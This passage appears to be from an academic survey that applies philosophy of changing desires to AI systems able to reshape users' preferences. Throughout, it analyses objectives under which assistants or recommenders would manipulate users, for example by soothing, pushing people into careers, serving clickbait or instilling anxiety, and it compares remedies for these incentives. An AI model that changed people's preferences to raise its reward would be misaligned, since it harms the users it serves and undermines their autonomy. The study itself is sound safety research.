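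A harder objection concerns the deaf-blind American author Helen Keller. Suppose she rates her actual life at 15 but would rate a life without her disabilities at 20 if she were living it. By the diagonal rule, the life without them is better for her, but she actually prefers her own life because it contains the achievements she cares about. Bykvist replies that what a person should wish for can depend on more than her well-being, including moral and artistic achievements. He adds that if such achievements are part of well-being, Keller's actual life may be better for her. The objection has most force against someone who thinks that only attitudes matter, because such a person cannot give the second reply.

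In his comments, McKerlie accepts Bykvist's solution "when that solution is characterized in the broadest possible way" for cases in which a choice creates one of two possible future selves. In a separate article, *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, McKerlie (2007) considers choices that affect times when a person will have different values. He sets out three positions. The person could take both sets of values into account, decide by her present values, or judge each time by the values she will have then. He groups these as views that treat the problem as finding the right attitude towards time.

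*Comments on Dennis McKerlie's 'Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time'* (Bykvist, 2007) responds to McKerlie's article rather than to the comments. Bykvist agrees with most of the article, especially its criticisms of the present-aim theory and the prudential view. He also concedes some of the difficulties that McKerlie raises for Bykvist's own theory of conflicts across time. The two therefore agree on the choice between possible selves, while Bykvist's position on conflicts between earlier and later values remains less settled.

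### What an optimizer would choose

Bykvist calls the diagonal answer one building block of a complete theory. He says it doesn't cover conflicts across time or the creation and satisfaction of new preferences. The following derivation therefore goes further than he does by applying the rule to an AI system that can affect what its user wants.

Suppose Alice's assistant can leave her alone, help her eat well, or soothe her worries until she is content with fast food. The first two options don't change her preferences. The numbers are invented.

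| | Towards being left alone | Towards being helped | Towards being soothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice if left alone | −10 | 20 | −30 |
| Alice if helped | −10 | 20 | −30 |
| Alice if soothed | 5 | −5 | 25 |

If the assistant could only leave Alice alone or help her, the diagonal rule would select helping, by 20 to −10, and Alice would agree. If the assistant can also soothe her, the rule selects soothing, because the soothed Alice rates her life at 25. Health-minded Alice rates the soothed life at −30, but the rule doesn't count that rating and would select soothing even if it were −3,000.

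Let u_θ(c) be how much a person in state of mind θ favours living in circumstances c. An assistant that took Alice's present state of mind as given would look for the circumstances she favours most. Under the diagonal rule, it looks for the highest u_θ(c) among all the combinations of θ and c it can bring about. The highest score is never lower than it would be with her state of mind fixed, and it is higher whenever some self the assistant could produce would favour some available circumstances more than the present Alice favours any. In that case every best policy changes her, so the rule creates an influence incentive.

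The rule can also favour lock-in. Suppose that, left alone, Alice would gradually become more demanding and rate her life at only 15, but the assistant could keep her as she is, rating it at 20. Following the rule, the assistant would prevent the change, even if the more demanding Alice would be better informed and glad to have changed.

The case of the hated life and the loved one shows why the rule has these results. Bykvist uses it to show that absolute attitudes matter, and his verdict that the loved life is better seems obvious. But the two lives could have these numbers and differ only in the person's attitudes. If they do, a system could turn the hated life into the loved one by changing only how she feels about it. Anyone who thinks this might leave her no better off should not find the verdict obvious without knowing what else differs between the lives.

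The diagonal rule does avoid some kinds of manipulation. If wanting something meant preferring it to its absence, a system could instil a desire not to have a headache, keep the person free of headaches, and count this as a benefit. Bykvist observes that most people are neutral about not having a headache and only dislike having one, so on his account the system gains only by creating positive attitudes that it can satisfy. Like the real-time-reward objective, the rule also protects Derek from being pushed into poetry, as long as he would be at least neutral about the life he leads otherwise.

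Designers might try to keep these advantages while excluding any preference that the system produced. Bykvist's thesis opposes excluding preferences on the grounds that they depend on the agent's choice, and Derek's case illustrates one reason. His hatred of being a poet would exist only because the assistant had pushed him into becoming one. If the designers excluded that hatred, only his earlier ambition would count, so the assistant would push him to become a poet.

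A narrower exclusion would count only informed and autonomous attitudes, following Bykvist's assumption about the grid. If the assistant soothed Alice with false claims about her diet, her contentment would not count. The exclusion would rule out deception, but not a slow change that she understood at every stage, unless that change was not autonomous. The designers would then need an account of which changes are autonomous, but the grid does not provide one.

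As in Bob's case, the result also depends on the scale used to compare the selves. Halving the soothed Alice's numbers would lead the system to help her eat well instead. A system that estimated the strength of preferences from what people say could raise its score by making Alice more effusive, without making her like her life any more.

A designer could accept the diagonal rule as an account of how well a person's life goes and still deny that a system may turn her into whichever self would score highest. Bykvist's answer about Helen Keller allows this position because it separates well-being from what one should wish for. But he meant his rule to guide a person choosing her own life, who at least decides for herself to become someone else. When an assistant chooses for Alice, she has not made that decision, so the designer needs a further principle about when the assistant may change her.

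## Whether replacing a desire is as good as satisfying it

Alice wants to eat well. Her assistant can help her do that, or it can soothe her until she is content with fast food. Both methods leave her with fulfilled desires, so anyone who wants to maximize fulfilment has to decide whether they are equally good. Bykvist's diagonal rule and the real-time-reward objective both treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under the real-time-reward objective, changing a person can be the best policy if the horizon is long enough.

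*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) calls this question the problem of prudential neutrality. It concerns what a person ought to do for her own sake, leaving morality aside. The usual example comes from *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2019). Faith is a respected Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or she can take a pill that permanently replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. In Yu's version, she has no desire to be a pilot before she takes the pill. Either choice gives her one fulfilled desire of the same strength, so the desire theory seems to imply that she should be indifferent. Most people would say that she should take the tests.

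The assumption of equal strength makes the problem look milder than it is. If the pill gave Faith a desire of strength 6, the theory would favour the pill. Even at equal strength, a small difference in cost would decide between the two options, and it may often be cheaper to change what someone wants than to send her into space. In the notes to *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey grants that people usually have a practical reason not to try to change their preferences, because it is hard and may fail. He adds that it would not help to count only the preferences Faith would have if she were rational and fully informed, since we can imagine a pill that changes those too.

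### A machine that makes people want whatever happens

*The Desire Machine* (Forrester 2024) presents the most extreme version of Faith's pill. It adapts Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could simulate any experience a person wanted. Most people think it would be bad for them to plug into Nozick's machine, which counts against the theory that happiness is all that matters. Forrester's machine leaves the world as it is and performs minor brain surgery that makes the person desire everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she loses any motive to change things and becomes lethargic. Desire theorists can explain why someone should avoid Nozick's machine, since it leaves her desires about the outside world unfulfilled. But Forrester's machine fulfils all her desires, so their theory implies that she should enter it.

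Forrester uses the machine to pose a dilemma about how to evaluate a change of desire. If we judge the change by a person's earlier desires, we must reject nearly all change, as the case of childhood desires showed. If we judge it by her later desires, each possible new desire comes out best by its own standard. Suppose she could come to want either to travel to Mars or to take up woodworking. We could break the tie by preferring woodworking because it is easier to achieve. But if desires that are easier to fulfil are better to have, the best are those already fulfilled, and the machine supplies exactly these. Requiring a change to be good by both her earlier and her later desires wouldn't help, because any change that is bad by her earlier desires would still fail.

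The philosopher Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a similar machine that deletes every unfulfilled preference and then adds the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Counting only desires about a person's own life would exclude the desire about fish, but it would still include a passionate desire to go on living exactly as she already does.

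### Desires that the story leaves out

Yu defends the ordinary desire theory by arguing that people tacitly assume Faith has other desires. Most of us want to keep the desires that make us who we are. A lifelong Red Sox fan, for example, wants the team to win and also wants to go on caring whether it does. We also tend to dislike changes to our minds made by artificial means. Someone would not mind having come to love classical music through her friends, but she might mind if she learned that a drug was responsible. And most people want their lives to be meaningful, which on the account Yu favours involves setting goals, working towards them and achieving them. If Faith has any of these desires, the tests fulfil it and the pill frustrates it.

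Yu then considers a pill that also gives Faith a counter-desire, such as a desire to have lost her old ambition. In Yu's example, her desire to be an astronaut has strength 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has strength 3. If a frustrated desire subtracts its strength from the total, taking the tests scores 5 + 3 = 8. The pill scores 5 − 3 = 2, plus the strength of any counter-desire it adds.

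| Strength of the counter-desire | Take the tests | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Yu accepts that Faith should be indifferent, as far as her own good is concerned, when the counter-desire is twice as strong as the desire it opposes. Yu considers this a small enough drawback to accept, partly because Faith might still have a reason of self-respect to honour her existing commitments. But the last row is harder to accept. Faith's desire to keep her ambition only means that the new desires must be stronger to outweigh it, and a system that can choose their strength can always make them strong enough.

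Zinke offers a way to avoid even this loss. If a person has a higher-order desire that nobody interfere with one of her desires, one can remove the higher-order desire first, so that she no longer objects when the other desire is changed. This wouldn't work on Faith's dislike of artificial changes to her mind, since removing it artificially would itself be such a change. Zinke concedes that desires of this kind cannot be removed without frustrating them, but notes that fulfilling enough other desires could outweigh the loss.

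Yu's defence also depends on when frustrated desires count. Suppose the pill removes both Faith's ambition and her desire to keep it, so that she wakes with neither. The −3 then belongs in the sum only if a desire can count against her after she has lost it. A concurrentist has to leave the −3 out or limit it to the moment when the pill takes effect. Yu's reply therefore fits best with the view that desires held at any time count.

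### Whether the fulfilment or the thing desired has value

Yu's calculation gives the pill 5 points for a desire that Faith doesn't yet have. Whether it should do so depends on a distinction that Rabinowicz and Österberg examine in *Value Based on Preferences* (1996) and that Bykvist's thesis also used. When people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, the fulfilment interpretation, which Österberg and Bykvist defend, places the value in their getting what they want. The object interpretation, which Rabinowicz prefers, places it in the rainforest's survival.

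The two interpretations give different results for Faith's pill. On the fulfilment interpretation, the pill creates something good, the combination of wanting to be a pilot and being one. Every new desire that comes with its object is a gain in this way, so the desire machine produces many gains. On Rabinowicz's version of the object interpretation, value belongs to the things people actually want, and we judge hypothetical situations by those actual desires too. Faith actually wants to be an astronaut. If she wants this even for a life in which she has stopped caring about it, giving her a desire to be a pilot adds nothing of value, because being a pilot is not among the things she actually wants.

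Rabinowicz gives several arguments for his interpretation in a shorter Swedish article, *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996). One is that it keeps values close to people's motives. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of curiosity wants the understanding, and may not care that he would also be getting something he wants. Rabinowicz also adapts an argument by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If fulfilment were the only thing people cared about, they would have no desires to fulfil. A theory that values only fulfilment therefore relies on people caring about things that have no value in themselves according to the theory.

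The object interpretation is a problem for anyone interested in well-being. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that it is not a form of utilitarianism, because it implies that the rainforest would keep its value even if nobody cared about it, and that a world without any preferences could be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) adds that, depending on what we actually want, it could recommend choices that ignore the desires of the people in the situation we are judging. In Faith's case, it would imply that she gained nothing from thirty years as a pilot, a career she loved.

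Van Roojen describes a version of the object interpretation that can avoid this result because it uses the desires people would have in the situation being judged. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, notes that the two interpretations may agree about how well off a person is. Once Faith has taken the pill, she wants to be a pilot, so being one can be good for her on either interpretation. Whether new desires count as a gain therefore depends on whether we accept Rabinowicz's rule that only actual desires count.

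That rule helps less when one person changes than when we compare her with someone purely hypothetical. If Faith takes the pill, her later desire to be a pilot is as actual as her earlier ambition. To rule out the pill, someone who accepts the object interpretation has to say which of her actual desires confer value. If only her present ones do, the result is close to the present-aim theory. Dorsey gives weight to desires from other times as well.

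### Ignoring desires that depend on the choice

Dorsey defines a person's prudential ordering at a time as a ranked list of the things that would benefit her then. On a desire theory, the list contains whatever she desires at that time, ranked by how strongly she desires it. Her welfare score is how well off she is overall. Dorsey denies that she should always do whatever gives her the highest score. On his view, her reasons come from the things on her lists, and she has more reason to pursue whatever ranks higher.

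To deny that Faith has a reason to take the pill, Dorsey also has to exclude things that would be on her lists only because she took it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change ...*, reconstructs this part of the view from Dorsey's later book, *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). A fact cannot count in favour of an action if it would be a reason only because the person performed that action. Being an astronaut is on Faith's lists whatever she does, but being a pilot is on them only if she takes the pill. So she has a reason to take the tests and no reason to take the pill. Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that there is no prudential reason for or against it, and on this view her mistake would be failing to become an astronaut.

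Heathwood at first took Dorsey to mean that only desires held at the time of action matter, but found that Dorsey also counts past and future desires. Dorsey's reply therefore supports the view that desires from every time count, except those that depend on the choice. Its main drawback is that the prudent option need not be better for the person than the alternative. Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, yet thinks that only one option is prudent. Heathwood notes that someone could avoid this result by adopting an idea Sidgwick described, that a person's future good is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw all the consequences. Faith would then be better off as an astronaut. But this judges the change by her earlier desires, so it faces the first half of Forrester's dilemma again.

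Yu objects that people sometimes have a prudential reason to change what they want. Someone who prefers Japanese food might come to prefer Burmese food strongly if she tried it. A would-be violinist without talent would struggle for money and self-esteem, but could do well as an engineer. Dorsey can probably explain both cases, since the diner already wants to enjoy her dinner and the violinist already wants to avoid poverty. Yu's third example, a man who strongly wants to be taller, is harder. If his longing makes him unhappy, he has an existing reason to get rid of it. If the longing never troubles him, it is less clear that he would gain anything by losing it.

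Zinke makes a similar point with the example of a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Zinke thinks that if no lessons could help, her parents should try to interest her in something else, such as painting. This suggests a rule that one should fulfil existing preferences when possible and change them only when that is impossible. Zinke doubts that a theory on which only fulfilled preferences matter could justify this rule, which seems to rely on the value of autonomy or of remaining the same person. The rule also gives an AI system a reason to make an inconvenient desire impossible to fulfil, unless its designers separately prohibit this.

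Heathwood thinks that Faith's two options are equally good, as a concurrentist theory implies. He suspects that three things distort our judgement: our dislike of mind-altering pills, how long Faith has had her ambition, and the fact that being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot. In his version without a pill, Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about the decision a little longer. She already has all the relevant information, so further thought would only make the job seem more appealing to her. Dorsey's rule implies that she should choose now, because her later preference depends on her thinking longer.

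Heathwood also imagines a man called Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. It seems absurd to say that he would be making a mistake by thinking for longer. This is good evidence against a general prohibition on changing one's desires, but weaker evidence about Faith, because Riesen has no attachment to his preference for white. Yu can explain this difference by Faith's desire to keep her ambition. Yu also reaches the same conclusion as Heathwood about a child who could equally well be made to want vanilla ice cream instead of chocolate.

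In another of Heathwood's cases, Steven has severe depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't care now what weather he gets, or even whether he will like it. He should clearly take the drug that makes him like the cold. But he will have that preference only if he takes that drug, so Dorsey's rule seems unable to count the preference as a reason to take it.

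A defender of Dorsey could answer that Steven will presumably want to live somewhere with weather he likes whichever drug he takes, and that only the first drug fulfils this general desire. But many people also have a general desire that their wishes come true, whatever those wishes turn out to be. The desire machine would fulfil that desire perfectly, so if it counts too, Dorsey would need the person's more specific desires to outweigh it.

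An AI system that followed Dorsey's rule as Heathwood reconstructs it would gain nothing by instilling new desires, but it could still prevent desires from forming. Suppose Alice, left alone, would become more demanding next year. If the system prevents this, the desires she would have had do not count against it, because whether she has them depends on what the system does. Dorsey's notes suggest a different standard, based on the desires a person will have unless she alters them. This would count Alice's more demanding desires, but only if there is a fact about how she would otherwise have developed. Dorsey allows that there may sometimes be no such fact, and that what prudence requires would then be indeterminate.

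### Coherence with existing desires

Another reply to the desire machine is that a change in desires is rational if it makes a person's desires fit together better. For example, someone who wants something should also want the means to it, and her desires should not conflict with her desires about what to desire. Changes that improve this fit build on what she already wants, whereas the machine replaces nearly all her desires at once. This reply supports something close to the deliberative version of the present-aim theory, since each change starts from the person's current desires and adjusts them by reflection.

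Forrester raises three objections. First, when people revise their beliefs, observation gives them new information about the world, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires. Dorsey once proposed using people's judgements of the lives they have lived, but someone in the desire machine would judge her life to be excellent. Second, coherence is too strict, since an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five, and also too lenient, since a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. Third, even if coherence shows that a person ought not to enter the machine, it still implies that her life would go better inside it. Dorsey's reply has a similar problem, since it too separates what a person ought to do from what would make her better off.

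One reply to the objection about growing up is that people grow up in many small steps, each of which makes sense given the one before. But the same would be true of a slow desire machine that altered a few desires each month and always chose changes that fitted the rest. An assistant that knew Alice well would be better placed than most people to find such changes.

### Whether the object merits the desire

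Forrester's own solution is to judge desires by their objects. He compares desire with attitudes such as fear, which is fitting when its object could harm the person who fears it. Similarly, he thinks that a desire represents its object as good, and that it is more or less fitting depending on how desirable the object is. The more fitting a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits her. If sᵢ is the strength of a fulfilled desire and fᵢ is how fitting it is, one simple way to write her well-being is

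W = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ.

People who leave the desire machine want every injustice that occurs and nothing to change. Forrester holds that such desires are not fitting and therefore contribute little to well-being, however many of them are fulfilled. So she should not enter, and she would also be worse off if she did. Fittingness can vary between individuals: it is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food, but not for Forrester.

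On this reply, how much a fulfilled desire benefits someone depends partly on something other than what she wants, so the standard is no longer purely preference-based, as Forrester acknowledges. Of the earlier views, the reply is closest to the critical version of the present-aim theory, which also assesses desires by more than deliberation. It fits the judgement that the content of the Russian nobleman's ideals matters more than when he held them. But it does not settle what Faith should do. If flying jets and going into space are equally worth wanting, the pill and the tests are still equally good by this standard.

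Fittingness does not rule out every version of the machine either. Suppose it gave a person strong desires only for good things that were already happening, such as the survival of the forests and the happiness of her friends, and removed her desires for anything she lacked. All her desires would be fitting and fulfilled, but she would still have no reason to get out of her chair. To explain what has gone wrong, Forrester would need to say that it can be bad for her to lack a fitting desire, such as the desire to end an injustice. This would take the theory further from what the person actually wants.

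A strong enough desire can still outweigh a more fitting one. Suppose Alice's desire to eat well has strength 6 and fittingness 0.9, while contentment with fast food has fittingness 0.4. Multiplying strength by fittingness, helping her eat well is worth 5.4. Making her content with fast food is worth 4 if the new desire has strength 10, but 5.6 if it has strength 14. Designers could prevent this by limiting how strong a desire can fittingly be, but they would then have to decide both what Alice should want and how much she should want it.

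## Whether comparison with no AI separates a person's own change from influence

Designers who would rather not decide what Alice should want could look at how she came to want it. If she would have lost interest in healthy food anyway, the assistant should respect the change. If she lost interest because the assistant soothed her, her new preference should not count. To apply this test, designers need to know how she would have developed without the assistant, which the inaction baseline describes. Carroll and colleagues examine three objectives that use this baseline.

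### Scoring by the preferences she would have had

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time if the system had done nothing. The best policy maximizes

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ, given π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where π_noop is the inaction policy and P is the probability that, under it, the person would be in state of mind θ at step t. Suppose that Alice, left alone, has a 30 per cent chance of giving up on healthy food by December. Health-minded Alice gives a salad 10 and a burger −10, while the Alice who has given up gives them −5 and 10. In December, the assistant scores a salad at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 and a burger at −4.

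The assistant's actions do not affect these weights, so it cannot raise its score by giving Alice preferences that are easier to satisfy. The objective also avoids permanent lock-in. Suppose that Bob is a conspiracy theorist when a ten-step interaction starts. Without the system, he would return to his natural state by the second step, so the objective uses the conspiracy theorist's standard for the first step and natural Bob's standard for the other nine. The best policy is to show one video and then stop, which scores 100 + 90 = 190. Bob remains a conspiracy theorist for one step longer than he would have without the system, then recovers.

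This result disappears if the system replans at every step, because it then also recalculates the baseline from Bob's current state of mind. At each step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist who would like one more video, and watching it ensures that he will still be one at the next step. Carroll and colleagues calculate that such a system never stops showing him videos. Designers therefore have to specify when the baseline starts as well as what "doing nothing" means.

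The weights also don't depend on what has happened to Alice. If she gives up on healthy food without any encouragement from the assistant, her new preferences still have a weight of only 30 per cent in December, and the assistant goes on recommending salad. The assistant should respect this change because it is her own, but its objective averages over all the preferences she might have developed.

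Derek's case shows that the objective can still favour influence. Without the AI, he would keep wanting to be a poet but do nothing about it. The objective therefore scores every step by his preference for being a poet, and the highest-scoring policy is to push him into a life he will hate.

Carroll and colleagues find a similar failure in a clickbait example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a news service rates an ordinary story 2 and clickbait 3. One piece of clickbait disillusions her for good, and she then rates an ordinary story 0.5 and clickbait 0. If the service had shown her only ordinary stories, she would have gone on trusting it. The objective uses the ratings she would have given in that case, so it scores clickbait at 3 on every step, and the service keeps showing it to her after she has stopped enjoying it.

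### Forbidding any departure from her own course

Designers could instead require the system to leave the person's development as it would have been. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective maximizes the real-time score, but only among policies π for which

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}, given π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}, given π_noop).

Every possible sequence of states of mind must be exactly as likely with the system as without it. This rules out influence by definition, so the system can't convert Bob or push Derek into poetry.

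Requiring changes to be as likely as they would be without AI rules out much ordinary help. Alice's chance of giving up has to stay at 30 per cent. If the assistant's recipes make cooking easier and lower the chance to 20 per cent, it must either withhold them or discourage her in some other way. States of mind in this model also include beliefs and moods, so even answering a question could break the rule. Designers could exempt small or trivial changes, but they would then have to say which changes are trivial.

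### Acting only where every state of mind agrees

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows some influence. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when the preferences of state of mind θ judge every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach.

Each of the person's possible selves must judge the policy to be at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one self's standards without being worse by another's.

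In the researchers' example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is worst. The rule permits either kind of persuasion and does not choose between them. The rule never compares scores from different states of mind, so dividing all the conspiracy theorist's scores by twenty would not change its recommendation for Bob. The real-time objective and Bykvist's diagonal rule both depend on such comparisons.

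The drawback is that any reachable state of mind can block a policy, even one the person will never be in, so a system with more ways of changing people is permitted to do less for them. In the example used to test Bykvist's rule, Alice wants help when she is thinking about her health, but would rather be left alone once the assistant has soothed her. Helping her therefore fails the test, and the assistant does nothing. If the assistant were unable to soothe her, the soothed state would be unreachable and it could help.

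A natural fix would be to count only the states of mind a person might reach if the assistant left them alone. The soothed Alice would then have no say, and the assistant would help. But the Derek who hates being a poet would have no say either, because he exists only if the assistant pushes him. The ambitious Derek's approval would be enough, so the assistant would push him into poetry.

ParetoUD can also approve influence that leaves someone feeling worse. Making Charlie anxious about dehydration lowers his score by the standard he has at the time. Yet the calm Charlie and the anxious Charlie both prefer drinking two units to drinking one, and the anxiety lowers the anxious Charlie's score by the same amount whether he drinks one unit or two. The anxiety therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and ParetoUD approves making him anxious.

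### How often only inaction remains

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five of their cases. Where several policies tie, they list the one that seems least desirable. In the clickbait case they treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Serve clickbait | Leave alone | Make anxious |
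| Constrained | Leave alone | Leave alone | Serve news | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Serve news | Leave alone | Make anxious |

The constrained objective recommends inaction in all five cases, ParetoUD in four and the natural-shifts objective in two. None of the three lets the trainer nudge Diana off the couch. The researchers built these cases to expose failures, so the proportions do not show how often a real assistant would do nothing. Each case also gives the system only one or two alternatives to doing nothing, and all of them can change the person. A real assistant can book a train without changing what anyone wants for its own sake. The table is better evidence about systems whose purpose is to change people, such as the trainer.

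### Penalizing shifts in a simulated recommender

Two years before the general model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried a less strict use of the baseline in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They added a penalty for moving users away from preferences that the designers had some reason to trust.

Ideally, they wanted to know how a user's tastes would develop if she could see and process all the available content without a recommender narrowing the choice. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substituted one who receives random recommendations. To predict how her tastes would develop, they trained a model on records of the lists that users had seen and the items they had chosen. The model infers a user's likely preferences after each choice, given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate a new recommender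 by predicting a choice from its list, adding that choice to the history and repeating the process. Designers could thus estimate a recommender's effects before releasing it.

The penalized objective scores each chosen item by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations, then adds the three scores. In effect, it mixes the real-time, initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives. The researchers describe the mixture as a hedge, because using initial preferences alone would reward a system for keeping people the same.

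The test used simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users near two other points on the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving others there. The training data were 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, with another 2,500 held back for checking. The next table gives average total scores over 1,000 histories for systems trained directly on the simulated users.

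| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and moved nearly everyone's preferences to the same region. Users ended up satisfied with items they would have disliked by their original standards. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to where they started or would have drifted, and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalized system's high sum is weak evidence that it served users well, since the researchers trained it to maximize that sum.

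Real designers would have to rely on the learned model for both training and evaluation. When the researchers did this, the penalized system still scored higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the harmful system. But the model overrated the harmful system, estimating its sum at 7.17. Judged by the preferences users would have had under random lists, that system's true score was −1.83, but the model estimated 1.48. The model ranked the two systems correctly, but its estimate would have misled a designer who used it to decide whether a single system was safe. The users were also simulated, with preferences that followed a model from economics, and the researchers chose a setting that would reward influence.

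### Ignoring the effects that run through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for influence in another way. They divide the state of the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's preferences are their main example. The system scores an action by its effects on reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate part. If a is the action, ā a default action, π the policy the system expects to follow afterwards and Z the delicate state, the score is

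U(π, a, Z_ā),

meaning the total reward after action a if the delicate state had developed as it would have after ā.

The simplest example is a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no gain from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path. The robot responds to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

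A music service built this way could follow a listener's taste from jazz to pop, but it would gain nothing by changing that taste. This is closer to what Alice's designers want than an objective that keeps her as she is. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws the same distinction, saying that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is often better than having an incentive to preserve them, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

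The score describes a situation that nobody can observe, in which the world has responded to one action and Alice's preferences to another. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot establish these effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Removing the incentive to change preferences does not guarantee that the system leaves them alone. A service that learns to recommend accurately will show a jazz fan more jazz, which may narrow her taste even though the system is not rewarded for narrowing it. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, and they consider proving stability an open problem.

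Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence, since their definition requires only that every best policy change the person's development. An objective can therefore create an influence incentive under their definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. The wider definition covers more harm, but also changes that no design could easily avoid.

### Shorter horizons as an alternative

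If influencing people increases a system's reward because the system plans far ahead, the simplest remedy is to shorten its planning horizon, which requires no baseline. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence, since a system trained over three steps cannot learn a method that takes ten. It can also leave too little time for the reward gained through influence to exceed the reward lost in exerting it, which is why a system optimizing real-time reward converts natural Bob only when the interaction lasts at least three steps.

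But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. In the clickbait case, a service that looks one step ahead serves clickbait because it scores 3 points and news scores 2. Over ten steps, serving clickbait first and news afterwards scores 3 + 9 × 0.5 = 7.5 because of the lost trust, while serving only news scores 20. A longer horizon solves most of the problem, though the best ten-step policy still serves clickbait at the last step, when there is no later loss to count. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait, but warn that the same change could let a system learn to make people addicted.

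In one constructed case, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gains 1 point a step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of six to fifteen steps. Cutting the horizon from ten steps to five would therefore remove the incentive to influence, but cutting it from twenty to ten would create it. Designers cannot know whether a change in horizon will remove or create the incentive without knowing how the rewards of influence develop over time, and a system may have many kinds of influence available at once.

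Looking one step ahead does not prevent harm in the five cases either. Carroll and colleagues calculate that a system that does this pushes Derek into poetry, serves clickbait to trusting readers and makes Charlie anxious.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is looking. Krueger and colleagues trained simple agents to maximize only their immediate reward in a game against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point but raised the next one by a whole point. A short-sighted agent should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did. They then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Although the reward was unchanged, many of the agents now cooperated, because those that did scored higher over time and were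 copied more often. In a separate test without this method, three of five agents trained with another standard algorithm also kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

In both versions of the test, the developers intended the agents to ignore the future. The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its investment. This returned cooperation to nearly its original level in most tests.

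Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. With population-based training, the service became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests shifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, the shift was larger only above 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly capable systems found the incentive. Context swapping did not work well here.

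Farquhar and colleagues ran their method 100 times in a version of the same simulation. It reduced the final shift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, while context swapping slowed the shift at first but eventually increased it. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore made the service safer but not completely safe, since users' interests still shifted. Even random recommendations shifted them, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw.

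### What would have happened without the system

The random recommender also raises doubts about the baseline. In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation, random lists moved users' tastes towards the opposite region from the one favoured by the ordinary recommenders. A random list depends on what the catalogue contains, so if most of the available videos promote conspiracy theories, the "natural" Bob may become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues likewise concede that treating news as the default in the clickbait case is somewhat arbitrary.

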